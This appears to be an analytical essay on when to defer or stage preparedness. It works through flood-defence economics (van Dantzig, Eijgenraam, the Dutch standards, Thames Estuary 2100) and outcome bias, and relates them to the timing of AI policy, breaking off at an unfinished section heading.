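# Historical cases of deferring or staging preparedness for specific threats, and what they imply for AI

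## What it means to defer or stage a defence, and how past decisions can be judged

Preparedness is work done before a harm arrives to reduce the damage it causes. Most decisions about it are also decisions about timing. A government that learns of a possible flood, epidemic or software fault can pay for protection at once, wait until the danger is clearer, or take a first step and leave the rest for later. Spending early risks paying for protection against a threat that never comes or comes in another form, while spending late risks getting protection that is not ready in time. Governments and firms have faced this choice over flood defences, the year 2000 computer date fault, H5N1 bird flu, and the swine flu vaccination programmes of 1976 and 2009.

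Policymakers now have to decide when to act on the risks of artificial intelligence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed. How much the older cases help with this dilemma depends on what people postponed in each case and what they could still do later.

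### Terms

Threat-specific preparedness, such as a vaccine against a single virus strain, helps against one identified threat and little else. General preparedness, such as hospital capacity or tested backups, helps against many threats. A specific measure may be of little use if a different threat arrives. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", meaning influenza, and that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times. The UK therefore had little general capacity to fall back on when the disease was not the one it had planned for.

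Deferral means choosing to postpone a measure until more is known about the threat. Staging means splitting the measure into steps, taking the early ones now and the later ones only if evidence justifies them.

Suppose a household has an old boiler that may fail in winter. Its savings are general preparedness, since they could also pay for a car repair, while a new boiler is threat-specific. The household defers if it decides in September to keep the old boiler until it knows more about its condition. It stages if it picks a model and has the pipework measured now but does not yet buy. The lead time runs from the decision to act until the measure protects people, here perhaps three weeks from ordering the boiler to having working radiators. The warning time runs from the first clear sign of trouble until serious harm, here perhaps two weeks from the first drop in pressure to the breakdown.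 A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that starts the next step, such as two pressure drops in a month, after which the household orders the new boiler.

With these figures, a household that waits for the first drop in pressure will spend a week in the cold, however closely it watches the gauge. To avoid this, it can shorten the lead time by measuring early, pick a trigger that comes sooner, or work from the calendar. If hard frost usually starts on 1 December, the last useful day to order is 10 November, which planners call a decision point.

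Deliberate deferral differs from neglect in that someone made the choice, someone keeps watching, and a later response remains possible. The difference may not be visible from outside. A household that chose to wait before replacing its boiler and one that never looks at the gauge both still have an old boiler in December. Scholars of business strategy draw a similar line around the "real option", which is a right, but not an obligation, to take a further step later. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that a series of investments is not an option merely because one follows another. When a firm's choices keep changing as it explores, it loses a structured way to decide when to give up, and the "option" becomes hard to tell from drift. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reduces this argument to three requirements: a credible right to act later, a limited downside,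 and a real decision when the time comes.

Of these three conditions, limited downside is the hardest for public defences to meet. The buyer of a financial option can lose no more than its price, but a government that defers a sea wall risks having a town flooded. The other two conditions depend on how the deferral is organised. A plan with written triggers, like the one for London's tidal Thames, is more likely to satisfy them than a project whose funding is postponed from year to year.

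### Why waiting can have value

Waiting has value when information arrives before anyone has committed money they cannot recover. In an invented example, a measure costs 100 if a government buys it now, and it works fully. The threat arrives with probability 0.3 and does 400 of damage if the government is unprepared. A government that waits can buy a late response for 130 once the threat appears, and need not buy it otherwise.

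| Choice | Cost if the threat stays away (70%) | Cost if it arrives (30%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never act | 0 | 400 | 120 |
| Wait; late response always works | 0 | 130 | 39 |
| Wait; late response works half the time | 0 | 130 or 530, on average 330 | 99 |

If the late response is certain to work, waiting costs well under half as much as acting now. If it works half the time, the advantage has shrunk to 1. The break-even point follows from setting the two average costs equal. Write *s* for the chance that the late response works:

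0.3 × (130 + 400 × (1 − *s*)) = 100

Dividing both sides by 0.3 gives 130 + 400 × (1 − *s*) = 333.3, so 1 − *s* is about 0.508 and *s* is about 0.49. The government should have acted at the start if the success rate was below roughly 49%.

Once the threat has arrived, the late response costs 130 and saves 400 × *s* on average, so it is worth buying whenever *s* exceeds 32.5%. This is lower than the 49% needed to justify waiting. If *s* is between the two thresholds, a government that has waited should still respond, even though it was wrong to wait. A vigorous late response is therefore poor evidence that the deferral was sound.

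The break-even rate also depends on how likely the threat is. If the probability is 50%, the late response has to work 82.5% of the time for waiting to break even. Above a probability of about 77%, waiting is worse even if the late response never fails, because it costs more than the early one. Doubt about the early measure weakens the case for acting now. If the measure has only an 80% chance of fitting the threat that comes, acting now costs 124 on average, slightly more than doing nothing.

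Staging can help when money spent now would raise *s*. Suppose a late response would work 40% of the time without preparation. Waiting then costs 111 on average, and acting now is better. Now suppose that spending 10 today on standby capacity (factories, staff or supplies kept ready for a quick response) would lift the rate to 90%. The average cost falls to 61, including the 10, and staging is better than either acting in full now or simply waiting. Tewari, a venture investor modelling how firms adopt AI, finds the same condition for a pilot project, which beats waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the project costs. A first step that makes the later response no faster or more reliable only adds a small expense.

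Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, worked out this idea for environmental decisions, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) did so for business investment. The OECD's handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that a country may keep or clear for farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the forest may also hold valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest is irreversible, so waiting lets the country learn what the forest is worth while it can still choose. The handbook defines the value of waiting as the expected result of waiting minus that of the better of the two immediate commitments. In the earlier example, this value is 61 if the late response always works and 1 if it works half the time.

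Waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, a commitment that is hard to reverse, and a prospect of learning. The last is the easiest to take for granted, but the OECD handbook points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will not shrink. It also warns that both acting and waiting can be irreversible. With global warming, for example, money spent on control cannot be recovered, and damage that builds up during the wait cannot be undone. The handbook finds few studies of how much the value of waiting matters in practice. One of them, on forests in Costa Rica, found that it mattered much less than ordinary disagreements about what the forest was worth. Something similar probably holds for emergencies, where the arithmetic is easy but the result depends almost entirely on the success rate of a response that nobody has yet tried.

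### Judging a past decision

Suppose the late response works nine times in ten. Waiting then costs 51 on average, against 100 for acting now, so a careful government waits. But there is a 3% chance that the threat arrives, the late response fails, and the total cost is 530. A government that acts now has a 70% chance of paying 100 for protection against a threat that never appears. Either government can look foolish afterwards without having reasoned badly, and the one that waited can look far worse.

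People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions, including the odds the decision-maker knew. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of good and bad outcomes, the average gap was 0.70 points.

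That experiment was small, and each student saw both versions of a case, so many repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still about 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count, so holding that principle evidently does not remove the bias. The participants were members of the public reading a paragraph about surgery, and an inquiry with months to work and access to the files may do better.

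Baron and Hershey argue that outcomes can still help people judge decisions in two ways. When nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. People can also learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions. Flood managers get a new result every winter, but influenza pandemics come only a few times a century, so one mild or severe pandemic is little evidence of whether planners judged the odds well.

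Successful prevention is also hard to judge, because it can leave no evidence of the harm it prevented. When a river rises against a new flood wall, the gauge records its height, and an engineer can work out which streets would have flooded. But a repaired program that runs normally looks just like one that never had a fault, so people could go on disputing whether the year 2000 repairs had been necessary. In such cases, an observer can learn what would have happened without the measure only by looking at a place, group or period that went without it.

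The losses from acting too soon can be just as hard to see as those from acting too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about premature AI regulation, since nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. Counting only visible losses therefore underestimates both, and it is not obvious which it underestimates more.

Governments seldom appoint a commission to study a policy that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey remark in passing, so the best-known deferrals are disproportionately those that failed. If 10 of 100 deferrals end badly, and inquiries follow 8 of those and 2 of the other 90, a reader who knows deferral only through inquiries will see it fail eight times in ten, when the true rate is one in ten. Cases of early action are selected in a similar way, since an expensive programme against a threat that faded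 also attracts investigators. The well-known episodes over floods, flu and software all involved large sums, public quarrels or both. We can learn a lot from them about how a late response fails or why an early one misses its target, but we cannot use them to estimate how often either happens.

Past episodes leave several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. An economic model, like the example above, can identify the cheapest timing for given odds and costs, but it cannot show that the odds were right or that anyone would have acted when the trigger was reached. Long-run monitoring, such as decades of water-level records, shows whether a threat grew as planners expected, though not how a different plan would have fared. Comparisons between countries come closest to showing what would have happened without preparation, but countries that prepared less often faced a smaller threat to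 begin with. A randomised trial can establish that a vaccine or drug works in the people who took it, but not whether it would reach a whole population in time. Auditors can find out what the money bought, what expired in storage and what arrived late, but the fact that a stockpile went unused does not prove that buying it was a mistake. A fair judgement depends on what officials knew at the time and which alternatives they rejected. Inquiries are the best source on both, although their members already know the outcome when they assess those decisions.

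## Economic calculations of when to build flood defences

On 1 February 1953 a North Sea storm broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. The flood killed more than 1,800 people there and covered over 150,000 hectares. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) reported that it cost the country 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The government appointed a committee of hydraulic engineers, the Delta Commission, to prevent another such flood. In October 1953 one of its advisers asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and David van Dantzig had a provisional answer by December. Later economic work on when to build flood defences, in the Netherlands and elsewhere, builds on that answer or corrects its mistakes.

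### The best height for a dike

Until a few decades before the flood, Dutch engineers built dikes to withstand the highest water level recorded at the site. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that higher levels became rarer at a steady rate, with no sign of a ceiling. Any dike therefore has some chance of overflowing each year, and someone has to choose how small that chance should be. A higher dike costs more to build but reduces expected flood losses, so Van Dantzig sought the height that minimised the sum of building costs and expected losses.

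The simplest version needs five quantities:

- *P* is the probability of a flood in any one year with the dike at its present height.
- *a* is the rate at which that probability falls per metre of extra height.
- *V* is the loss if the land floods.
- *d* is the discount rate, the yearly return that money could earn elsewhere.
- *c* is the cost of each extra metre.

If the builders add *h* metres, the yearly flood probability falls to *P*e^(−*ah*), and the expected loss per year is *PV*e^(−*ah*). A payment of 1 guilder every year for ever has a present value of 1/*d*, because that sum in the bank would earn 1 guilder a year. The total cost is therefore

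*ch* + (*PV*/*d*) e^(−*ah*)

The first term grows with *h* and the second shrinks. At the minimum, a little more height costs exactly as much as it saves, so the derivative is zero:

*c* − (*aPV*/*d*) e^(−*ah*) = 0

Rearranging gives e^(*ah*) = *aPV*/(*dc*), and taking logarithms gives the best height to add:

*h*\* = (1/*a*) ln(*aPV*/(*dc*))

If *aPV* is smaller than *dc*, the result is negative and the dike is already high enough.

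This example uses van Dantzig's values of *V* = 20,000 million guilders and *a* = 2.6, with illustrative values of *P* = 0.01, *d* = 0.03 and *c* = 100 million guilders. Then *aPV* is 520 million and *dc* is 3 million, a ratio of about 173. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 5.16, and dividing it by 2.6 gives 1.98 metres. Adding about 2 metres costs roughly 200 million guilders. It cuts the flood probability from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 17,000 a year, and the expected loss from 200 million guilders a year to little more than 1 million.

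| Change to the example | Best height to add |
|---|---|
| None | 1.98 m |
| Loss *V* twice as large | 2.25 m |
| Cost *c* twice as large | 1.72 m |
| Flood probability *P* ten times smaller | 1.10 m |
| Rate *a* half as large | 3.43 m |

Because of the logarithm, large errors in the money figures change the answer only slightly. An error in *a* matters much more, and *a* is the hardest figure to check because statisticians have to extrapolate from ordinary high tides to floods that nobody has measured. When van Dantzig's colleagues used only a group of storms with similar tracks, their estimate of the extra height that halves the probability rose from 21 to 25 centimetres.

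Van Dantzig could find no defensible price for a human life, so he doubled *V* to cover deaths and social disruption. He wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose this factor. He also doubted that a country facing so few floods should be guided by an average over many possible ones. For the constants he knew least about, he used the most unfavourable values that still seemed realistic. Together, these values gave a safe level of 6.73 metres above the Dutch datum. He thought this too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 metres.

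### When to build, and how much at a time

The formula gives the height to build to, but not when to build. In 1953 nobody needed a date, because the dikes were plainly too low. But the danger grows with time, as the land sinks, the sea rises and people put more property behind the dikes. Van Dantzig allowed for this by planning to raise the dikes again at regular intervals, 75 years in his main calculation. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, found this solution both incomplete and wrong. Van Dantzig had sized the first raising to allow for all future growth in wealth, and the later ones only to restore lost height.

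Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch planning bureau CPB, instead tracked the expected yearly loss, the flood probability multiplied by the damage. If wealth grows at rate *g* and the water rises by *r* metres a year relative to the land, this loss grows at rate *b* = *g* + *ar*. Van Dantzig's cautious figures were 2% growth and a rise of 1 centimetre a year, so *b* is 0.02 + 2.6 × 0.01, or 4.6% a year.

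Each time engineers raise a flood defence, they incur a fixed cost regardless of the height added, which favours a few large raisings. Without it, and with a constant cost per centimetre, the cheapest plan would be to add a little height every year. Interest favours smaller raisings, because building height that nobody needs for fifty years ties up money in the meantime. The best compromise is a repeating cycle, which Eijgenraam compares to restocking a warehouse. The expected loss climbs to an upper limit, a raising brings it down to a lower one, and it begins to climb again. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, a later paper on the same model, derives this cycle as the best of all possible plans.

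Delaying the raising of a flood defence by a year saves a year's interest on its full cost, including the fixed part, but exposes people to a higher expected loss for that year. The time to build is when the interest saved equals the extra expected loss. The size of each raising determines how long it is until the next, because a raising of *u* metres divides the expected loss by e^(*au*), and the loss takes *au*/*b* years to return to its earlier level.

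Eijgenraam applied this to Central Holland, the area that includes much of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, using van Dantzig's figures, a 4% discount rate, a fixed cost of 61.7 million guilders and 42 million per metre. The best plan was to add 2.36 metres at once and then 1.29 metres every 73 years. Each later raising costs about 116 million guilders, so a year's interest is 4.6 million. That matches the fall in expected loss, from about 4.8 million a year just before the work to under 0.2 million just after it. (These are 1953 values; the model holds the limits on the loss constant and lets the permitted flood probability fall as wealth grows.)

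In 1953 the expected loss for Central Holland was 76 million guilders a year, nearly 16 times the upper limit. Delaying the first dike raising by a year would have saved only about 6.4 million in interest, so another year of study would have had to be worth about 70 million guilders to justify the delay.

### The Dutch standards of the 2010s

Dutch law sets a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each of the country's 53 large dike rings, which are areas enclosed by dikes or high ground. For decades these standards were based on figures from 1953. In 2008 a second Delta Committee advised making all of them ten times stricter, because the population had almost doubled and the economy had grown fivefold. The estimated cost was €11.5 billion.

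The government had also commissioned a cost-benefit study, which Eijgenraam and colleagues (2014) describe in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*. They used a model to find when, where and by how much to raise each ring's dikes over at least 300 years to minimise building costs plus expected flood damage. The model was more realistic than earlier versions because it included the higher cost of raising an already high dike and allowed each ring to have up to ten stretches with different costs and risks. This made the number of possible plans too large to check one by one, so the team used an optimisation method with a yes-or-no variable for whether to raise each stretch in each period.

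Most of the work went into estimating the inputs to the calculation. The research institute Deltares divided the country's main dikes into 652 sections and estimated the cheapest way to raise each section by each of 20 amounts. A survey of people living behind the dikes put the value of preventing one flood death at about €6 million, compared with €2.5 million for a road death.

The study found that only three regions needed stricter standards: parts of the Rhine and Meuse area, the southern part of the Flevoland polder, and some dike rings near Rotterdam. The strictest standards belonged along the rivers, where a flood would be deepest, but the law had put them along the coast. The work in the three regions would cost €3.7 billion, €7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. The responsible minister accepted the results in 2012, and the committee's chairman later agreed with them.

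The saving is an estimate of how much spending the country could postpone, compared with a recommendation it had not yet adopted. The chosen projects would each avoid damage worth at least 5.5% of their cost in the first year. The rest averaged 1%, so Eijgenraam and colleagues suggested postponing them. Postponement leaves the Netherlands with roughly €80 million a year in expected damage, which is 1% of €7.8 billion. The team also estimated that the chosen projects would prevent about €10 billion of damage by 2050, but this figure adds up yearly benefits without discounting them. The case for acting in the three regions still looks strong, though the first-year returns are better evidence for it.

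### Paying for flexibility on the Thames

The Dutch model fixes a full schedule of raisings for an assumed rate of change. Another approach is to build defences now that can be raised cheaply later, and to decide on raising them when the sea level is better known. This is a real option in the sense of the previous section. Woodward, Kapelan and Gouldby (2013) tried to measure its value at Thamesmead in east London in *Adaptive flood risk management under climate change uncertainty using real options*.

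They sorted the area's 79 defences into five groups and gave the planner two chances to act, fifty years apart. Each time, the planner could raise the walls, widen their foundations to support higher walls later, choose one of four levels of maintenance, or delay. The second decision depended on whether the sea had risen past a threshold. A computer calculation determined both the threshold and the measures to take.

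There were too many combinations to test them all, so the team used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It began with 500 strategies and scored each for cost and for flood damage avoided, averaged over 1,000 possible paths of sea-level rise. It then combined and altered the better strategies to produce the next set, and repeated this for 200 generations. The result was a set of strategies whose cost could not be reduced without giving up some protection.

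The strategy with the highest net value was to start by widening the foundations of three groups of defences and raising two of them, then raise the walls again only if the sea rose by more than 37 centimetres. Another strategy, which deferred any decision to widen the foundations until the second step, avoided almost the same damage but cost £4.31 million instead of £1.88 million. Widening the foundations at the start was therefore 56% cheaper than deferring that decision.

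The value of flexibility itself is harder to isolate. Woodward and colleagues compared flexible plans with rigid ones of similar cost over the same 1,000 paths. In one pair, the rigid plan had a net value of £47.0 million and the flexible plan £66.4 million. They report the gain as 29%, which is its share of the flexible plan's value; relative to the rigid plan, it is 41%. But the rigid plan in this pair maintained the walls without ever raising them, so much of the gain is probably the value of higher walls. In the other pair, both plans raised the walls, and net value was £75.2 million for the rigid plan and £82.4 million for the flexible one, a gain of just under 10% relative to the rigid plan.

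Even that may overstate the advantage of flexibility, because the computer had designed the rigid plans for a single path of sea-level rise and the flexible ones for all 1,000. A fairer comparison would include a rigid plan designed for the whole range, which the study lacks. The team had also altered some of the local data, so the amounts in pounds do not describe the real Thamesmead. The finding about foundations is more useful because it comes from comparing two flexible strategies designed for the same futures.

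### What the models take for granted

All these calculations start from a known range of futures. Van Dantzig's figures are a rare case that can be checked against fifty years of outcomes. Eijgenraam found that the Dutch economy had grown by about 3.8% a year, nearly twice the assumed 2%, while the water at Hook of Holland had been rising at only 22 centimetres a century instead of the assumed metre. By luck, the two errors almost cancelled, so expected loss grew by 4.4% a year instead of 4.6%, and the best first raising of the dikes changed by only 3 centimetres. If both errors had been in the same direction, the dikes would have been far too low or needlessly expensive.

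Knowledge of a risk can also change suddenly. In 1993 and 1995 the Rhine and Meuse rose to the top of some dikes, and in 1995 the authorities evacuated more than 250,000 people. No flood followed, but engineers concluded that extreme flows were more common than they had thought. Their estimate of the expected loss therefore jumped, even though the rivers themselves may not have changed.

The models also depend on planners learning about sea-level rise early enough to act on it. In the Thamesmead study, if the sea follows a high path for the first fifty years, it stays on an equally high path for the next fifty, so a planner who checks the gauge at the halfway point learns a great deal about the rest of the century. A real planner would learn less, which would make flexibility less valuable.

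Even good information may come too late if defences take long to build. Large Dutch projects take 15 to 25 years from decision to completion. If expected loss grows by 4.6% a year and the government starts only when the loss reaches its upper limit, the loss will have doubled or tripled by the time the dike is finished. Eijgenraam and colleagues therefore set the legal standard stricter than the level at which new work should be complete. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008) explain in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* that planners on the Thames allow for both the lead time and a margin for error when they set a decision point.

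These calculations are useful only if governments act on them, and the Dutch have done so only in part. Van Dantzig advised a height of about 6 metres at Hook of Holland, which meant raising the dikes by 2.15 metres, but the government chose 1.15 metres. The Delta Commission had guessed that floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water levels above the design height, because dikes would often survive some overflow. Van Dantzig thought the chosen height was clearly too low. In 1995 some river dikes did not even meet the legal standard. A model that assumes every step will be taken on time and in full will overstate the value of waiting in a country where the next step may come decades late or at half the planned size.

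### The case for adaptive pathways

Some planners think the search for a best plan is itself the problem. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which outcomes matter or how likely the possible futures are. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) argue in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* that under those conditions a plan that is optimal for the most likely future will probably fail if a different one occurs. A fixed plan designed to be tolerable in most futures will probably fail too if events fall outside them.

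Their alternative is the adaptive pathway, a plan that sets out several sequences of measures and the points at which to switch between them. Planners first set a target, such as having water shortages no more than once in ten years. They then estimate when each measure will stop meeting that target under different scenarios, which they call its sell-by date. They draw the measures as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with transfer stations where they can switch from a measure that no longer meets the target to others that do. Finally, they choose which steps to take now, what to protect so that later steps remain possible, and which observations will trigger a switch.

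Haasnoot and colleagues applied this to the IJsselmeer, the large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in droughts. They judged that existing policy would be enough for about 30 years. Raising the spring water level by 10 centimetres, which needs no new infrastructure, would be enough until 2050–2060. Raising it by 60 centimetres would be enough until 2070–2090, and by 1.1 metres beyond 2100. There was no reason to start with the largest measure, since it might never be necessary and would still be available later. Their plan began with more efficient water use and flexible lake levels, while planning rules kept the shores clear in case the water level had to be raised.

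The method does not require agreement on probabilities, and it shows what a government must do today to be able to act later. However, its dates are uncertain. They came largely from expert judgement and earlier studies, and newer model results had already moved the date when existing policy would stop being adequate from about 30 years away to about 50. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that natural variation can hide a change in river floods for a long time, so a trigger based on peak flows may come too late. Sea level, land use and population change more gradually and are easier to track. The researchers also point out that politicians sometimes prefer to keep targets vague, and without a clear target no one can say when a measure will stop being adequate.

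### The economists' reply

Woodward and colleagues argue that planners need not choose between optimal and robust plans, because they can define robustness, such as good performance across many futures, and then search for the plan that best meets that definition. Eijgenraam and colleagues tested their calculated standards with 10,000 random draws from 13 uncertain quantities. The 80% range for a standard of 1 in 2,000 a year ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. But the ranking of the dike rings, which the government needed in order to choose three regions, hardly changed.

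A stronger reply is that the timing rule compares this year's expected loss with this year's interest, so the decision to build depends very little on a forecast of the distant future. If the sea rises faster, the expected loss sooner reaches the limit that triggers building, but the limit itself stays roughly the same. This is why Eijgenraam and colleagues can state that their recommended standard does not depend on the climate scenario. The economic optimum is therefore already something like an adaptive plan with a trigger. But expected loss cannot be read off a gauge. Engineers have to calculate it from flood probabilities and damage estimates, which have the wide range just described.

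Pathways also leave open which route to take, and cost estimates can decide between them. The IJsselmeer map included two ways to keep the surrounding land safe as the sea rises: let the lake rise too and heighten the dikes around it, or hold the lake down with large pumps. Haasnoot and colleagues scored costs only with plus signs, and suggested cost-benefit analysis of pathways as a next step. In their illustrative plan, they preferred a higher lake in the long run on safety grounds. A cost-benefit study in 2012 favoured the pumps, with an expected saving of about €1 billion, and the government chose them. *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2017) gives this as one of several cases in which the Dutch used such studies within an adaptive programme to compare the robustness and flexibility of different strategies. Bos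 and Zwaneveld work at the CPB, which carried out or checked much of this work, but the case is persuasive.

Klijn, Asselman and colleagues, a group that includes Haasnoot, object that the government describes its policy as adaptive but has based the new standards on a single high-end view of the future. Random draws do not fully answer this objection, because they vary the numbers in a model but not its structure. The Dutch models assume that floods happen when water flows over a dike that is too low. Eijgenraam noted in 2006 that other kinds of failure played a large role in early results from another Dutch study, and that the flood walls of New Orleans had collapsed under pressure long before the water reached the top. The later team replied that overflow is the deciding cause wherever dikes meet engineering standards. For dikes that fall short of those standards, choosing the best height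 may not address the main cause of flooding.

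## The record of flood defences built in stages

The models in the previous section assume that each later step is taken on time, and only the history of real programmes can show whether it is. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published an adaptive pathway for the tidal Thames called Thames Estuary 2100, and it has since revised the plan once in full. The Netherlands has run a similar national programme for about as long. Congress authorised hurricane defences for New Orleans in 1965, but they were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

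### How the Thames plan works

The best-known part of London's flood defences is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich. Operators close it against storm tides, which form when a North Sea storm pushes extra water up the estuary on top of a high tide. Upstream of the barrier, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides. Downstream, the walls have to be tall enough to stop storm tides on their own. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* counts 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, nine major barriers and gates, and more than 400 smaller structures.

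As the sea rises, storm tides will eventually come over the walls downstream of the barrier. Upstream, ordinary tides will approach the top of the walls more often, and operators will have to close the barrier to keep them out. Frequent closing leaves engineers too little time for maintenance, so the agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Raising the upstream walls by half a metre would let operators leave the gates open on more tides, which would protect the barrier as well as the streets behind the walls.

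The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* divides the work into three phases. Until 2035, the agency and the other owners maintain the existing defences and plan the next ones. The Institution of Civil Engineers' project page, *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)*, puts the cost of the first-phase works that began in 2015 at £450 million. Between 2035 and 2050, the owners raise the walls, and the agency decides what to do about the Thames Barrier. After 2050, the agency carries out that decision, and the owners raise the walls again.

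The plan fixes how high each wall must be at each stage, but the dates can change. A wall 50 centimetres taller protects against the same water level whether that level arrives in 2050 or 2065, so new evidence about sea level rise changes only the deadline. Developers who rebuild a stretch of riverside for other reasons can build to the future height early, or leave a wall that is easy to raise.

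Seven options for the barrier remain open. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, or first create four flood storage areas in the marshes to lower storm tides and upgrade the barrier later. It could instead build a new barrier downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. These four options have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. The other three would add a second set of gates, and locks for ships, at Woolwich or at either of the new sites, so that operators could shut out many ordinary tides as well. Current projections do not justify their higher cost, though the agency expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whatever it builds first.

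Every five years the Environment Agency checks ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the barrier, people and property, erosion, habitat, social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. Every ten years it updates the whole plan. The ten-year monitoring report, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), suggests that some indicators are much better guides to timing than others. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose relative to the land by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. River flows also appeared to be increasing, but they vary so much that the agency could not tell a lasting change from chance. The number of homes in the area had grown by 17% since 2009. The number of business premises had apparently grown by 39%, but part of that increase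 came from better records.

The deadlines come from projections in which sea-level rise speeds up, not directly from the sea-level record. At 3.6 millimetres a year, half a metre of extra wall would last nearly 140 years, but the current plan allows only 40 years between the first and second raisings upstream. For its ten-year review, the agency used the highest rate in the official UK projections of 2018. Changes to the plan therefore depend mostly on a cautious forecast, and the tide gauges help to show whether that forecast is still credible.

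### What the 2023 update changed

The Environment Agency published its first full update in April 2023. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main changes, and the table shows them beside the dates that stayed the same.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream walls | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
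| Raise the upstream walls | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have that option in operation | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The earlier deadline for the upstream walls seems to show an adaptive plan working as intended. The evidence for it came from a computer tool that the agency developed with the University of Southampton in 2021 and 2022. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, explains that the tool simulates a range of possible futures and counts the barrier closures in each. The agency's earlier method relied on the average height of spring tides, the highest tides of each fortnight. The new tool also allowed for storm surges, forecasting errors, and tidal cycles that force more closures when they peak every few years. Accounting for these peaks and using newer climate data brought the deadline forward by 15 years.

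But the tidal cycles follow the Moon's orbit, and scientists could have predicted them in 2012. Part of the 15-year change therefore came from a better calculation from facts already available. The agency would have gained that part sooner if it had built the tool sooner, and monitoring the river could not have produced it.

The other two changes correct lead times. The agency still needs the new or upgraded barrier by 2070, but it now allows 30 years instead of 20 between choosing an option and having it in operation. Planning the downstream walls, which are due in 2040, will take 10 to 15 years, two or three times as long as the first plan assumed. If the agency had relied on the old figure and started planning in 2035, it would have finished between 2045 and 2050. Planning now has to start between 2025 and 2030, even without allowing time for construction.

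According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, the flood of 1953 created the pressure for the first barrier, planners chose its site in the late 1960s, construction began in 1974, and the Queen opened it in 1984. The barrier therefore opened about 31 years after the flood and roughly 15 years after planners chose the site. On this record, allowing 20 years after the decision was plausible, but it left little time for the land purchases and environmental assessments that a modern project needs.

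The 2023 changes show that the review process worked, but also that two lead times in the first plan were too short. The agency found both errors 17 years before the 2040 deadlines, early enough to correct them at little cost. A fixed plan with no scheduled review might have kept them for much longer. But rewriting a plan only once a decade gives its owners few chances to notice errors, and this rewrite was due in 2022. None of the ten headline indicators measures how long projects actually take. It would be sensible to add one that does, since the plan got lead times wrong twice.

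The update also reopened a choice the agency had narrowed in 2012, when it favoured either upgrading the barrier at Woolwich or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023, new information had shrunk the advantage of these two options over the others, so the agency put all the options back on the list. If the four leading options really are about equally good, the agency could choose now, because choosing the wrong one would do little harm. But if their costs are still very uncertain, more study could be very valuable.

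To keep every option open, the agency needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. In December 2025 it published maps of two areas of interest, one of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and one of 7 at Gravesend Reach, and it wants to secure the land it needs by 2050. Flood storage has a different obstacle, since it would work only if forecasts of storm tides became more reliable.

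When heavy rain swells the Thames, operators also close the Thames Barrier to keep the tide out and leave room for river water, which protects parts of west London. The Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* (2023) warns that the barrier cannot keep closing this often and still do its original job reliably. According to the agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, it will stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods from 2035, and it has promised to arrange other protection with the communities affected. If that protection comes late, people in west London will face a higher risk of flooding so that the barrier can last until its replacement is ready.

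### A decision point that may already be close

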